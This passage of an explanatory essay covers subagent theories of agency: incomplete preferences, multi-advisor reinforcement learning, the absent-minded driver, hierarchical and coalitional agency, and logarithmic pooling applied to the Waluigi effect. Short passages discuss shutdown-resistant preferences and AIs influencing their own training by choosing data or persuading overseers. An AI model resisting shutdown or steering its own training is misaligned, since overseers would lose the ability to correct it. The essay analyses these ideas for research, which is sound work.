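The theorem also helps explain the case of the man in the previous section who must choose between a poor life in a democracy and a secure life without political freedom. If he were indifferent, a slightly higher income abroad would settle the matter, but someone who has no preference can still lack one after being offered the higher income. His having one utility function for freedom and another for security would explain this.

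But the preferences do not determine how many members the committee has. The set *U* is convex, so it contains every weighted average of the utilities in it. An extra member whose utility was the average of the two pizza lovers' would never cast a deciding veto, because any change that benefits both of them also raises their average utility. Any number of such members could join without changing the committee's choices. A draft of the paper, circulated under the pseudonym Manolo Sr. (2002), interprets incomplete preferences either as those of an individual who is sometimes unable to decide or as those of a group whose members have different objectives, and the theorem holds under both interpretations.

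### Whether the members would merge

Wentworth later concluded that his original argument was wrong. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that the members of a committee could do better by agreeing in advance not to use some of their vetoes, and that such agreements would turn the committee into a single utility maximiser.

In their example, John and David share a pizza and will receive a few random offers to exchange it. The first two columns of the table give John's and David's utilities. The other two columns give the sum, first with equal weights and then with David's utility counted twice.

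| Pizza | David | John | Equal weights | David counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 | 8 | 12 |

John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but their vetoes block the route from mushroom to pepperoni through anchovy. John could promise to allow the first change if David promised to allow the second.

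A simplified version shows what David and John would gain by keeping the promises. Suppose they will get only one offer, equally likely to be a change from mushroom to anchovy or from anchovy to pepperoni. If both use their vetoes, they end up with mushroom or anchovy, and the expected utility is 2 for David and 1.5 for John. If they keep the promises, they end up with anchovy or pepperoni, and the expected utility is 2.5 for David and 2 for John.

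The promises don't always help both of them. If the offer of pepperoni comes three-quarters of the time, David's expected utility is 2.5 without the deal and only 2.25 with it, so he would refuse. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by adding chance to the contract. David could agree to give up his veto with a probability of one-third, decided by a random draw when they sign. They would then get anchovy as often as before, but pepperoni would replace some of the mushroom pizzas. David's expected utility would rise to 2.75, and John's would rise from 1.25 to 1.5.

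Once they have signed, their choices fit a single utility function. In the even case, equal weights rank pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, so an agent with those utilities would accept both trades. In the uneven case, counting David twice makes pepperoni and anchovy equally good, so such an agent could choose between them at random. More generally, if randomising is allowed, any plan that can't be improved for one member without harming another maximises some weighted sum of the members' utilities.

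Wentworth and Lorell conclude that incomplete preferences are unstable if they allow a gain of this kind. They draw the practical lesson for economists that if a market has no representative agent, someone could make money by arranging the missing contracts.

Defenders of incomplete preferences reply that an agent doesn't need to fill the gaps to get these gains. It can compare whole plans before the offers arrive and reject any plan that it considers worse than another. In the even case, accepting both trades is better for both members than refusing both, so an agent with the committee's preferences would plan to accept them. It would still have no preference between mushroom and anchovy, so it may take either. The loss therefore comes from an agent deciding one trade at a time and always keeping the current pizza when it has no preference.

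This reply answers the claim that incomplete preferences force an agent to waste opportunities. It does not fully restore the original committee, because an agent that plans ahead gives up the habit of staying put that made it look like a committee with vetoes. While the agent carries out a plan, an observer may be unable to tell it from an agent with one utility function. The gaps in its preferences would show only across several situations, if it weighed its members' utilities differently in each.

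Wentworth and Lorell say their argument is not fully rigorous and list several gaps. Their committee members are short-sighted when they trade but far-sighted when they sign the contract. This makes sense if a designer or evolution chose the members' preferences in advance, but it would be odd behaviour for the members themselves. If they planned ahead while trading too, the value of a mushroom pizza would depend on what they could later exchange it for, and would change as time ran out. They would then need to agree on a policy for responding to new information rather than on a fixed ranking. They might also disagree about which offers to expect. If David expects many offers of pepperoni and John expects few, there may be no probability that suits them both, although they could perhaps reach a deal through bets or insurance.

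The dispute matters for building a machine that lets people switch it off. Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, proposes training agents to have incomplete preferences. An agent that had no preference between shutting down and continuing would have no reason to give anything up to prevent a shutdown. Wentworth and Lorell think their argument counts against this idea, because training or self-modification might make the preferences complete. How likely this is depends partly on the agent's internal structure. If its members exist only in a mathematical description, they can't negotiate, so something else would have to change the agent's preferences, such as a training process that rewarded it for the gains.

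### Subagents with separate rewards

A committee can also be useful when the agent has always had a single utility function. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. The reward often has several sources. For example, a robot may earn points for finishing deliveries and lose points for hitting people. *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) divides such a program into subagents that each learn about one source of reward.

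Each subagent reports a number, called a Q-value, for every available action. The Q-value is the total amount of its own kind of reward that the subagent expects if the program takes that action now and then carries on in some particular way. A central arbitrator adds up the subagents' Q-values for each action and chooses the action with the highest total.

If subagents report how much they value each action, the arbitrator can choose a compromise that none of them would have recommended. Suppose a travel assistant has one subagent for price and another for comfort. The price subagent gives a coach 10, a standard train seat 8 and a first-class train seat 0. The comfort subagent gives the coach 0, the standard seat 8 and the first-class seat 10. If each recommended only its favourite, the arbitrator would have to choose between the coach and the first-class seat. Adding the values shows that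 the standard seat is best, with a total of 16 against 10 for each of the others.

Adding the values is legitimate because the rewards add up. If the program's total reward is the sum of the subagents' rewards, then for any fixed policy π, which is a rule for choosing actions,

Q^π(*s*, *a*) = Σ*ⱼ* Q*ⱼ*^π(*s*, *a*)

The left side is the value to the whole program of taking action *a* in situation *s* and then following π, and the right side is the sum of the values to each subagent of doing the same. The equation holds only if all the subagents evaluate the same policy. If each assumes that it will get its way from the next step onwards, they are evaluating different policies, and the program can't follow them all.

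Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, show how badly this can go. A program can reach one of two goals or wait, and reaching either goal ends the task. One subagent cares about the first goal and the other about the second. Let each goal be worth 1, and let a reward that arrives one step later count for 0.9 as much. If each subagent assumes that it will get its way next time, they report these values:

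| Action | Subagent 1 | Subagent 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the first goal | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Go to the second goal | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

The arbitrator chooses to wait. At the next step nothing has changed, so it waits again, and the program never reaches either goal. Waiting is really worth at most 0.9, because only one subagent can reach its goal. In general, the program waits forever if γ(*r*₁ + *r*₂) exceeds both *r*₁ and *r*₂, where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the values of the goals and γ is the discount for one step's delay.

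This looks like the old story of Buridan's ass, which is equally hungry and thirsty and dies because it can't choose between food and water. But the goals don't have to be equally good. If the second is worth only 0.8, waiting still scores 1.62 and the first goal scores 1. Adding some randomness to break ties wouldn't help either, because there is no tie. The fault is in the forecasts. Mathematically, the arbitrator adds up each subagent's best possible future, when it should be looking for the future with the best sum:

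Σ*ⱼ* max*ₐ* Q*ⱼ*(*s*, *a*) ≥ max*ₐ* Σ*ⱼ* Q*ⱼ*(*s*, *a*)

The two sides are equal only if some action is best for every subagent, so the error appears whenever they disagree.

Laroche and colleagues give another example, in which a character in a maze has three pieces of fruit around it, each two moves away in a different direction. Moving towards one takes it further from the other two. Walking into the wall on the fourth side leaves it where it is. If γ is between 0.5 and 1, walking into the wall gets the highest total, so the character does that indefinitely.

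The remedy is for each subagent to predict what the arbitrator will actually do. Suppose the arbitrator would choose the first goal at the next step. Waiting is then worth 0.9 to subagent 1 but nothing to subagent 2, for a total of 0.9. Going to the first goal now is worth 1, so the program goes. Laroche and colleagues prove that if every subagent evaluates the arbitrator's policy in this way and can see the full situation, the whole program learns the best possible policy. The subagents' values then add up to

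Q(*s*, *a*) = E[*r* + γ max*ₐ′* Q(*s*′, *a*′)]

where *r* is the total reward at this step, and *s*′ and *a*′ are the next situation and action. This is the standard equation for the best policy of a single learner.

Russell and Zimdars had found the same contrast between two common learning methods. Q-learning updates a subagent's values as though the next action will be the best one for that subagent, which leads to poor overall behaviour. Sarsa uses the action the program actually takes next, which leads to the best overall policy.

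Laroche and colleagues also tested a third approach, in which subagents assume that all future actions will be random. This avoids endless waiting but makes the program overly cautious. It wouldn't cross a bridge, for example, because random steps might take it over the edge.

They compared these approaches in Pac-Boy, a simple video game in which the player earns 1 point for each piece of fruit in a maze and loses 10 for touching either of two ghosts. The game has about 10²⁸ possible situations, too many to learn about one by one, but a subagent responsible for one piece of fruit only has to track where the player is and whether that piece is still there.

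When γ was 0.9, subagents that assumed the arbitrator would choose the actions they preferred sent the player to the middle of the maze, where it stayed until a ghost came close. Subagents that assumed random actions did better but rarely collected all the fruit. Subagents that predicted the arbitrator's choices played almost perfectly after ten rounds of training, though they had some trouble collecting the last few pieces. The proof did not guarantee their success, because they did not see the full situation.

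Subagents that assumed their preferred actions would be chosen also played almost perfectly when γ was 0.4. At that setting, a reward five steps away counts for only about 1% of its value, so distant fruit has little influence and the player goes to whatever is closest. Performance fell when Laroche and colleagues added random errors to the rewards, which obscured the small values of distant fruit. The subagents that predicted the arbitrator's choices did better even when the variance of the errors was 100 times larger.

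Unlike the pizza lovers, these subagents have no vetoes, and the whole agent has one utility function, the sum of theirs. Dividing that function among subagents makes learning easier and helps explain mistakes. An observer who saw only that the program never moved might conclude that it wanted to stay put, or that its aims conflicted too much for it to act. The Q-values would show that both subagents wanted to move and that each was wrong about what the other would let it do.

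### The driver who forgets

A single agent can also face a coordination problem with itself. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, imagine a man in a bar planning his late-night drive home. The second motorway exit leads home, which is worth 4 to him. The first leads to a dangerous area, worth 0. If he drives past both, he'll spend the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and he knows that when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

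He can't plan to drive past the first exit and take the second, because he must follow the same rule at both. If the rule is always to exit, he gets 0, and if it is never to exit, he gets 1. But he could also leave the decision to chance. Let *p* be the probability that he drives on at any exit he comes to. He takes the first exit with probability 1 − *p*, takes the second with probability *p*(1 − *p*), and reaches the motel with probability *p*². His expected payoff is

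*V*(*p*) = (1 − *p*) × 0 + *p*(1 − *p*) × 4 + *p*² × 1 = 4*p* − 3*p*²

This equals 4/3 − 3(*p* − 2/3)². The squared term can't be negative, so the payoff is highest, at 4/3, when *p* is 2/3. Tossing a coin at each exit would give him 1.25.

A single agent that maximises expected utility normally gains nothing by randomising, because a random choice between two plans can't be better than the better plan. Isbell proved in 1957 that randomising at each decision helps only if the agent may come to the same decision twice without telling the two occasions apart. The driver benefits because randomising lets him do different things at the two exits without knowing which is which.

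The puzzle begins when he reaches an exit. If he made the trip on 300 nights, he would come to the first exit 300 times and the second about 200 times, so he should believe with probability 3/5 that he is at the first. If he now reconsiders his rule, and assumes that he will follow the new rule at any later exit too, his expected payoff is

3/5 × (4*p* − 3*p*²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3*p*)

This is highest when *p* is 1/3. He has learned nothing unexpected and his preferences haven't changed, but he now wants to drive on half as often as he planned.

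The only rule he won't want to revise in this way is to drive on with probability 4/9. Its expected payoff, judged from the bar, is only about 1.19, compared with 1.33 for the original plan.

Treating the driver as a team of selves removes the conflict. Each self controls only what happens at the exit where it finds itself, and takes the other self's behaviour as fixed. Suppose the other self follows the plan and exits with probability 1/3. If this self exits, it expects

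3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5

If it drives on from the first exit, the other self gets 4 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3, an average of 2. If it drives on from the second exit, it gets 1. It therefore expects

3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5

The two actions are equally good, so neither self has a reason to depart from the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that in every problem of this kind, if a plan is best at the outset, no self can gain by changing only its own action.

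The result depends on how the driver forms his beliefs. If he instead gave equal weight to each night and divided that weight among the exits he passes that night, he would believe with probability 2/3 that he was at the first exit. Driving on would then seem better than exiting, with an expected payoff of 5/3 rather than 4/3. Piccione and Rubinstein show that somebody who forms beliefs this way can be led to accept bets that lose money on average, which is a good reason to count exits rather than nights.

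Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997), think the driver is correctly described as a team and that there was never a paradox, since at one exit he can't decide what to do at the other. Piccione and Rubinstein are less sure in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), a reply to their critics. The driver will be in exactly the same position at the next exit, so he might reasonably treat his decision now as evidence of his decision then. *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma*, an entry on the website LessWrong, notes that the two decisions are correlated only because of his poor memory. Aumann and colleagues are right that his choice now doesn't cause his later one. But whether he should ignore the correlation is disputed in decision theory, and describing him as a team assumes an answer.

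The team's members must also be interchangeable for the team to be equivalent to the driver. Piccione and Rubinstein discuss a version by Itzhak Gilboa in which the driver becomes two separate agents, either of whom may be the first to act. If both must follow the same rule, their best rule is the driver's plan. But if they can follow different rules, one could always exit and the other always drive on. Half the time the one who exits would act first, for a payoff of 0, and half the time second, for a payoff of 4. The average of 2 is better than anything the driver can achieve. He can't copy this arrangement because neither of his selves knows which one it is.

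Isbell interpreted such problems as those of an organisation whose many agents share the same interests but act at different times. Real organisations can have these problems when their agents are unable to communicate or when their instructions have to be kept simple. A software assistant that starts each session with no record of earlier ones is in a similar position, so its designers have to choose one rule that will work well across all its sessions.

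Treating the agent as a team also explains a kind of failure that is hard to understand in a single agent. In another of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, a person makes two choices and forgets the first before making the second. The best plan is to go right both times. But if each self expects the other to go left, neither can do better by going right alone, so the person may go left twice even though both selves want the same thing. To do better, the person would have to change both choices together, which is possible only by making a plan beforehand and trusting it later.

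## Agents made of agents at every level

The pizza committee and the absent-minded driver's team each have two levels, a whole and its members. Some researchers make the stronger claim that agents generally consist of smaller agents, which consist of still smaller ones, and that a single theory should cover every level. On this view, a part can be an agent in the same sense as the whole, unlike Minsky's mental agents, which were too simple to think.

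### Hierarchical agency

Jan Kulveit, in *Hierarchical Agency*, describes agents made of other agents, such as corporations made of departments, states made of citizens and bodies made of cells. He calls the whole a superagent and its parts subagents. A superagent need not be more powerful than its parts. A book club, for example, may have a purpose but is much less able to pursue it than any of its members is to pursue their own.

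Some groups are not agents, and Kulveit says he has no satisfactory account of what distinguishes them from groups that are. In practice he uses a test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and counts a group as an agent if it is useful to take the "intentional stance" towards it. This means predicting what the group will do by attributing beliefs and desires to it, rather than from the laws of physics or from what it was designed to do. Kulveit's essay is a conversation with Claude, which suggested that an ant colony would pass this test and a random crowd would fail it, and he agreed.

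One reader of Kulveit's essay proposed a more exact test, by which a decision is intentional if some combination of beliefs and utilities would make it the agent's single best choice. Suppose two agents can each choose heads, tails or the toss of a fair coin, and both choose to toss. Each may have a good reason, such as a belief that the other would anticipate and counter any definite choice. But no utility function makes two tosses the single best choice for the pair, because a random result can't be better on average than the best definite one. The pair therefore has no intention, even though its members do. If both choose heads, the pair can have an intention too.

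Kulveit wants a mathematical theory of such systems that meets three requirements. It must be "scale-free", meaning that it represents agents at every level by the same type of object. A theory in which agents vote and produce a contract would fail this requirement, because a contract isn't an agent. The theory must also be able to describe real situations, such as a superagent that gains agency while reducing that of its subagents. Finally, its objects must represent something like beliefs and goals. Kulveit thinks that Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, an existing mathematical theory of agents, are better suited to representing actions.

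Kulveit sees more promise in active inference, a theory from neuroscience and the work of Karl Friston. In AXRP's *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), he explained that its proponents regard it as a very general theory of agency in living systems. The theory treats goals as a kind of prediction. A hungry animal predicts that it will eat, and acts to make the prediction come true. This would allow one type of object, roughly a belief, to be used at every level.

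Kulveit compares the subject today to the study of conflict before game theory, when generals and gamblers each understood part of it but nobody had unified their knowledge. He hopes that a good theory could even define what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts. Some people suppress many of their desires in a sort of internal dictatorship, while others look for arrangements that all their desires can accept. An AI system trained to be both helpful and harmless might have different parts that track each aim, and he would like to be able to say how to settle conflicts between them fairly.

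### Coalitional agency

Richard Ngo, an independent researcher, reaches a similar view by asking how an agent's goals change as it learns. He had earlier argued that increasingly intelligent AIs might systematise their goals until they pursued something simple and, to people, worthless. But agents also have a reason to protect their existing goals. In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo gives the example of a medieval believer whose main goal is for his soul to reach heaven. If he becomes convinced that there are no souls and no heaven, he could drop the goal or adapt it, perhaps into avoiding torture while alive. To keep it unchanged, he would have to base his actions on elaborate hypotheticals in which God existed.

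Ngo makes three assumptions about how an agent balances these pressures. First, its goals behave like subagents that understand their situation and look after their own interests. Second, it has a higher-level goal of making its goals more systematic, which bargains with the others. Third, outside incentives affect each goal's bargaining power and how easily the goals can make binding agreements, but they don't dominate the agent's behaviour.

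Ngo raises an objection to each assumption. The idea that the parts of an AI understand their situation is speculative, and he thinks it becomes less plausible for lower-level parts. Bargaining might make no difference, since training changes a neural network whether or not its goals agree. He answers that AIs may come to influence their own training by choosing the data, deciding what to explore or persuading the people in charge. The hardest problem is enforcement, because a later version of an agent may find an old promise burdensome and regard whoever made it as foolish. Ngo suggests that an agent that breaks its past self's promises gives its future self an excuse to break the ones it makes now. This might help, but the later version could decide that it is wiser than the earlier one.

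If the assumptions hold, even unsophisticated goals could keep their influence by securing it early, as childhood ambitions sometimes do in adults. People might also affect the bargaining without intervening, since a subagent that shared human aims could gain influence by being able to warn them about the others, even if it never did. Ngo admits that all this is speculative and vague. He also worries that letting many subagents weigh in on every decision could make an agent dysfunctional, as can happen in organisations.

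The coalitional view differs from ordinary decision theory in how it combines aims. Suppose someone has ten free hours, and one part of her wants to spend them on music and another on sport, each valuing every hour equally. An agent that maximised a weighted sum of the two utilities would give all ten hours to the part with more weight. If the weights were equal, it would be indifferent between all divisions, even one that gave all ten hours to one part. The parts might prefer to toss a coin, or to agree on an even split and stick to it, but neither arrangement scores higher than all the others under any weighting. An agent that strictly preferred the coin toss to both possible results would violate the independence condition from the previous section. Ngo draws on work by Garrabrant, who rejects that condition for agents formed by bargaining.

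By contrast, Wentworth and Lorell's argument implies that members who can sign contracts have an incentive to become a single utility maximiser. The members might prefer a less efficient arrangement if they couldn't foresee every decision, or didn't trust each other to honour the result of a coin toss. So the dispute depends partly on how well the members can make and enforce agreements, which is also the weakest point in Ngo's account.

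### Whether the parts are agents

The claim that every agent consists of agents can be literally true only if the division goes on forever. A simple chess program seems to be a counterexample. It searches through possible moves, scores the resulting positions by a fixed formula and plays the move that leads to the best score. It is useful to say that the program wants to win, but not that the search or the formula wants anything.

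*Notes on Compositional Agency* describes two responses. The biologist Michael Levin holds that all intelligence is collective. On the notes' interpretation, this means that agency comes in degrees and that the parts of any agent have slightly less of it than the whole. This view avoids an abrupt cutoff but weakens the claim that agents are made of agents at every level, because the lowest parts may have so little agency that calling them agents is uninformative. Ngo suggested a stricter test, under which a part is a subagent only if it responds strategically to its place in the wider world. Most parts of most systems would fail this test, and the division into agents would end after a few levels.

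Agency doesn't always increase from one level to the next. A kidney seems less like an agent than either its cells or the animal it belongs to. Large groups may also have simpler aims than their members. *Notes on Compositional Agency* conjectures that groups of more than about a thousand people communicate too little to agree on complex values, and therefore tend to pursue their own survival. If so, a theory that treats every level alike would miss an important difference between a person and a state.

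Even when an agent's parts are also agents, mentioning them may not help explain what the whole does. The Portuguese man o' war looks like a jellyfish but is a colony of small organisms, so specialised for floating, stinging or digesting that none can survive alone. To predict what the colony will do, we can treat it as one animal that drifts and catches prey. Pressure to perform well might likewise make the parts of an AI system so subordinate to a shared purpose that they no longer have separate aims to explain.

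This objection is strong because Kulveit himself uses usefulness as the test, so the general claim has to be established one case at a time. The reinforcement learning program that waited forever between two goals is usefully described as an agent made of agents, because its subagents' separate forecasts explained a failure that was baffling from outside. Economists have a similar reason to study companies, although they could in principle describe each one as a web of contracts between individuals. The description isn't useful everywhere, as the chess program and the man o' war show.

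### Agents as probability distributions

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) offers a mathematical theory that uses one type of object at every level, as Kulveit demands. It represents an agent as a probability distribution over a finite set of outcomes. As in active inference, the distribution indicates what the agent tends to bring about. For example, an agent that likes cats assigns a high probability to seeing itself stroke one.

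The utility that agent *i* gets from outcome *o* is the logarithm of the probability it gives to that outcome, ln *Pᵢ*(*o*), which is known as the log score. Lee and colleagues choose this measure because developers train language models to give high log-probabilities to the text they are learning from. To combine agents, they average the utilities, using weights *βᵢ* that sum to one, and convert the result back into probabilities. This is logarithmic pooling:

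*P*(*o*) = (1/*Z*) × *P*₁(*o*)^*β*₁ × *P*₂(*o*)^*β*₂ × … × *Pₙ*(*o*)^*βₙ*

The number *Z* rescales the results so that they sum to one. The combination is another probability distribution, so it can be a member of a larger agent. Splitting a member into identical copies that share its weight doesn't change the combination, so a member can't gain influence by copying itself. Each member can veto an outcome by giving it a probability of zero, because the whole then gives it zero too. The theorems below assume that no member does this.

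Most language models do something similar at their final step. They score each possible next token (a word or part of a word), then exponentiate and rescale the scores to get probabilities. If each score is a sum of contributions from several sources, the distributions corresponding to those sources combine by logarithmic pooling.

The alternative is linear pooling, which takes a weighted average of the probabilities themselves. This is equivalent to choosing one member at random, with chances equal to the weights, and letting it decide alone.

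Lee and colleagues then ask whether a member is better off in the group. They define its welfare gap as its expected utility when outcomes follow the group's distribution, minus its expected utility when they follow its own:

Δ*ᵢ* = E*_P*[ln *Pᵢ*] − E*_Pᵢ*[ln *Pᵢ*] = H(*Pᵢ*) − H(*P*) − KL(*P* ‖ *Pᵢ*)

H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the group's distribution is from the member's and is never negative. A member can therefore gain only if the group's distribution has lower entropy than its own, by more than the KL divergence between them.

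### When everyone can gain

With two outcomes, pooling can't benefit one member without harming another. Suppose one part of a person would go out on 80% of evenings and stay in on 20%, while another part would go out on 40% and stay in on 60%. With equal weights, logarithmic pooling multiplies their probabilities and takes square roots:

- going out: √(0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 0.566
- staying in: √(0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 0.346

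After rescaling, the person goes out on about 62% of evenings and stays in on 38%. When there are two outcomes, a member that gives the first a probability of *xᵢ* has a welfare gap of

Δ*ᵢ* = (*x* − *xᵢ*) × ln(*xᵢ* / (1 − *xᵢ*))

where *x* is the group's probability for that outcome. This comes to about −0.25 for the part that likes going out and −0.09 for the part that likes staying in. They both lose because pooling moves each of them towards the option it likes less.

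If both parts favour the same option, the more moderate one gains and the other loses. Pooling the part that goes out on 80% of evenings with one that goes out on 60% gives a group that goes out on 71%. The moderate part gains about 0.04, because it gets its favourite option more often, and the other loses about 0.12. The group's probability always lies between the members' probabilities, so they can't both move towards the same extreme.

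A third outcome makes a compromise possible. Suppose two parts of a person are choosing dinner. Both usually choose pasta. One has fish as its second choice and almost never picks curry, while the other has curry as its second choice and almost never picks fish. The table shows how they combine with equal weights.

| Dinner | Fish lover | Curry lover | Logarithmic pool | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
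| Pasta | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.953 | 0.7 |
| Fish | 0.299 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.15 |
| Curry | 0.001 | 0.299 | 0.024 | 0.15 |

Under logarithmic pooling, each gains about 0.087 in expected utility. Most of the fish lover's fish dinners become pasta dinners, which adds about 0.215, and a few become curry dinners, which subtracts about 0.128. The curry lover gains and loses the same amounts, with fish and curry swapped. Each gives up its second choice in exchange for the other doing the same.

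Under linear pooling, each member loses about 0.85, because it now gets the dinner it can hardly stand 15% of the time. Lee and colleagues prove that, for any number of outcomes, linear pooling can never help one member without harming another. Averaging different distributions always produces one that is more spread out than they are on average, and any difference between the group's distribution and its members' adds to the loss.

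For logarithmic pooling, the paper proves that groups in which everyone gains exist whenever there are at least three outcomes, for any number of members and any weights that don't give one member all the weight. In its construction, as in the dinner example, every member has the same favourite and a different second choice. But some sets of agents are incompatible, meaning that at least one of them loses whatever positive weights are chosen.

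These results depend on deriving an agent's utility from its own probabilities. If agents could value outcomes in some other way, pooling could benefit everyone even with only two outcomes. For example, if two people each nearly always did what only the other wanted, pooling would make both actions equally likely and leave both people better off. The theory equates what an agent does with what it wants, so it excludes such cases and has trouble representing someone who expects rain and dreads it.

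Another odd consequence of the definition of welfare is that an agent's own distribution is not the best one for it. The fish lover would be happiest if pasta were certain, which would raise its welfare by 0.26 compared with its own choices. It could also gain about 0.13 without a partner by squaring its probabilities and rescaling them, so that it chose pasta about 85% of the time and fish 15%. That is more than it gains from joining the curry lover. So a positive welfare gap isn't good evidence of cooperation, since an agent can get one by becoming more decisive.

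Lee and colleagues could say that an agent chooses fish 30% of the time because it doesn't fully control what happens, so it does benefit from a group that reaches its favourite outcome more often. That makes sense for an agent that keeps missing its target, but not for one that likes a varied diet.

### When the whole gains and its parts lose

Lee and colleagues prove that what is good for an agent is not always good for its parts, though one theory may apply at every level. An agent can gain by joining a group while one of its own subagents loses, even if dividing the agent doesn't change what the group does.

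We can see this by dividing the fish lover, which chooses pasta 70% of the time, into two subagents with equal weight:

| Dinner | Fish lover as a whole | First subagent | Second subagent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasta | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.9423 |
| Fish | 0.299 | 0.7475 | 0.0575 |
| Curry | 0.001 | 0.0025 | 0.0002 |

These two subagents pool to exactly the fish lover's distribution, so the person still eats pasta about 95% of the time. The fish lover as a whole gains 0.087 from its partnership with the curry lover. But the first subagent, which mostly wanted fish, loses about 0.89. The second loses about 0.10, because it already had nearly all the pasta it wanted and now gets curry over a hundred times as often.

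The proof uses a more extreme version of the same idea. It starts with an agent that gains by pooling with an exaggerated copy of itself. This pooling only sharpens the agent's distribution. The proof then divides the agent so that one subagent assigns almost no probability to an outcome that the group sometimes brings about. As that probability approaches zero, the subagent's loss grows without limit.

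A compromise that is fair between agents may therefore be very unfair within them. For example, a merger can benefit a company and ruin one of its departments. Lee and colleagues show that such losses don't arise if the subagents are close enough copies of an agent that gains. But if someone divides a fixed distribution into parts that all differ only slightly from it, the parts can't all gain.

### Friendly and hostile personas

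Lee and colleagues apply their theory to the "Waluigi effect", named after the villainous counterpart of Nintendo's Luigi. People have reported that training a language model to have a good trait, such as helpfulness, can make the opposite trait easier to elicit, for instance through role-play. In the theory, Luigi is a friendly subagent and Waluigi a hostile one.

An example shows how increasing Luigi's weight can increase Waluigi's. Suppose a model's replies are either friendly or hostile, and it has three subagents. Luigi is friendly 80% of the time, Waluigi 20%, and an indifferent one 50%. If their weights are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the whole model is friendly 59% of the time. Moving 0.1 of weight from the indifferent subagent to Luigi would raise this to 62%. To keep it at 59%, another 0.1 must move from the indifferent subagent to Waluigi.

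The general theorem uses each subagent's log profile, which shows how much more or less than average it likes each outcome:

*vᵢ*(*o*) = ln *Pᵢ*(*o*) − E*_P*[ln *Pᵢ*]

Two subagents are opposed if the average product of their profiles, weighted by the whole's probabilities, is negative. Suppose Luigi's weight rises by a small amount *δ*, while the logarithms of the whole's probabilities change by no more than *ε* overall. If ‖*v*‖ is the size of Luigi's profile, then, ignoring smaller terms,

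*A* + *B* ≥ *δ*‖*v*‖² − *ε*‖*v*‖

Here *A* is the weight added to opposed subagents, with each addition multiplied by how strongly that subagent opposes Luigi. *B* is the weight taken from subagents that agree with Luigi, multiplied by how strongly they agree. If the whole agent hardly changes, the right side is positive, so something must offset Luigi's increase.

But Waluigi doesn't have to grow, because a decrease in other friendly subagents would also do. Lee and colleagues conclude that Waluigi must grow if it is the only opposed subagent and none of the others loses weight. Under those conditions, Waluigi would instead have to shrink to make room for Luigi, because the weights sum to one. The conclusion holds if Luigi's added weight comes from a neutral subagent, as in the example.

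The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the whole hardly changes. Lee and colleagues justify it by noting that developers often penalise a model for moving far from its earlier behaviour, so that it keeps its abilities. But developers train a model to be friendlier because they want its behaviour to change. If they allow enough change, Luigi can grow without any increase in Waluigi.

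Lee and colleagues also prove a theorem about the hostile persona, Waluigi. If only a small change to the model is allowed, deliberately bringing out Waluigi and then suppressing it reduces the probability of bad outcomes more than only reinforcing Luigi does, to a first approximation. They report no experiment testing this on a trained model, and the theorem doesn't cover the danger that developers might bring out a hostile persona and then fail to suppress it completely.

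Lee and colleagues warn against reading the results as a discovery about any particular model. "Luigi" and "Waluigi" name components of a probability model. The subagents in a decomposition need not correspond to a circuit or a persona inside a network, or to anything a person could interpret. If a trained network has components that combine in this way, the theorems constrain how those components can change, but they don't show that a trained network has such components.

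### Which division is the right one

That warning matters because subagents are easy to find mathematically. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution that gives every outcome some probability can be divided into any number of distinct subagents. We can even choose some of the subagents in advance and calculate the others so that together they produce the original distribution.

We can divide *P* into two subagents of equal weight by choosing any distribution *Q* as one and making the other proportional to *P*²/*Q*. Suppose an assistant answers helpfully 90% of the time, refuses 9% of the time and insults the user 1% of the time. If one subagent is a bully that insults the user 80% of the time and does each of the other things 10% of the time, the other has to answer helpfully about 99% of the time, refuse about 1% of the time and almost never insult anybody for the two together to reproduce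 the assistant's behaviour exactly.

The assistant "contains" a bully only in the sense that 10 contains 1,000, because 1,000 − 990 is 10. We could use the same calculation to find a bully in an assistant that insulted one user in a billion, or to find a subagent devoted to any other behaviour.

Requiring every subagent to gain from belonging to the group would exclude this division, since the bully loses about 1.64. But if one division meets the requirement, infinitely many do, because we can alter one subagent very slightly and adjust another to compensate, and every subagent will still gain. It is also unclear why real subagents would have to gain. In the internal dictatorships that Kulveit describes, some parts lose badly, and those are the parts he most wants a theory to account for.

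Lee and colleagues analyse a model's behaviour at a single step, where every division into subagents fits perfectly. A more demanding test would look for a few fixed subagents that reproduce the model's behaviour across thousands of prompts, with only their weights changing. Most collections of distributions can't be described this way, so finding such subagents would tell us something about the model.

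Even if we found two subagents that explained all the data, we still might not know what the model's subagents were. Suppose neither ever has a weight below 0.3. We could replace them with a more moderate pair, one that pools the originals 80 to 20 and one that pools them 20 to 80. With different weights, the new pair would fit every prompt equally well. To choose between the pairs, we would need evidence beyond the model's output, such as which pair corresponded to parts of the network that researchers could alter separately.

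Even that would show only that the model had separate parts. A distribution by itself doesn't notice anything or plan ahead, and the subagents in this theory don't bargain over their weights, so they would fail Ngo's suggested test of responding strategically to their situation. The theory does satisfy Kulveit's requirement that every level have the same type of object, but mostly because its definition of an agent requires very little.

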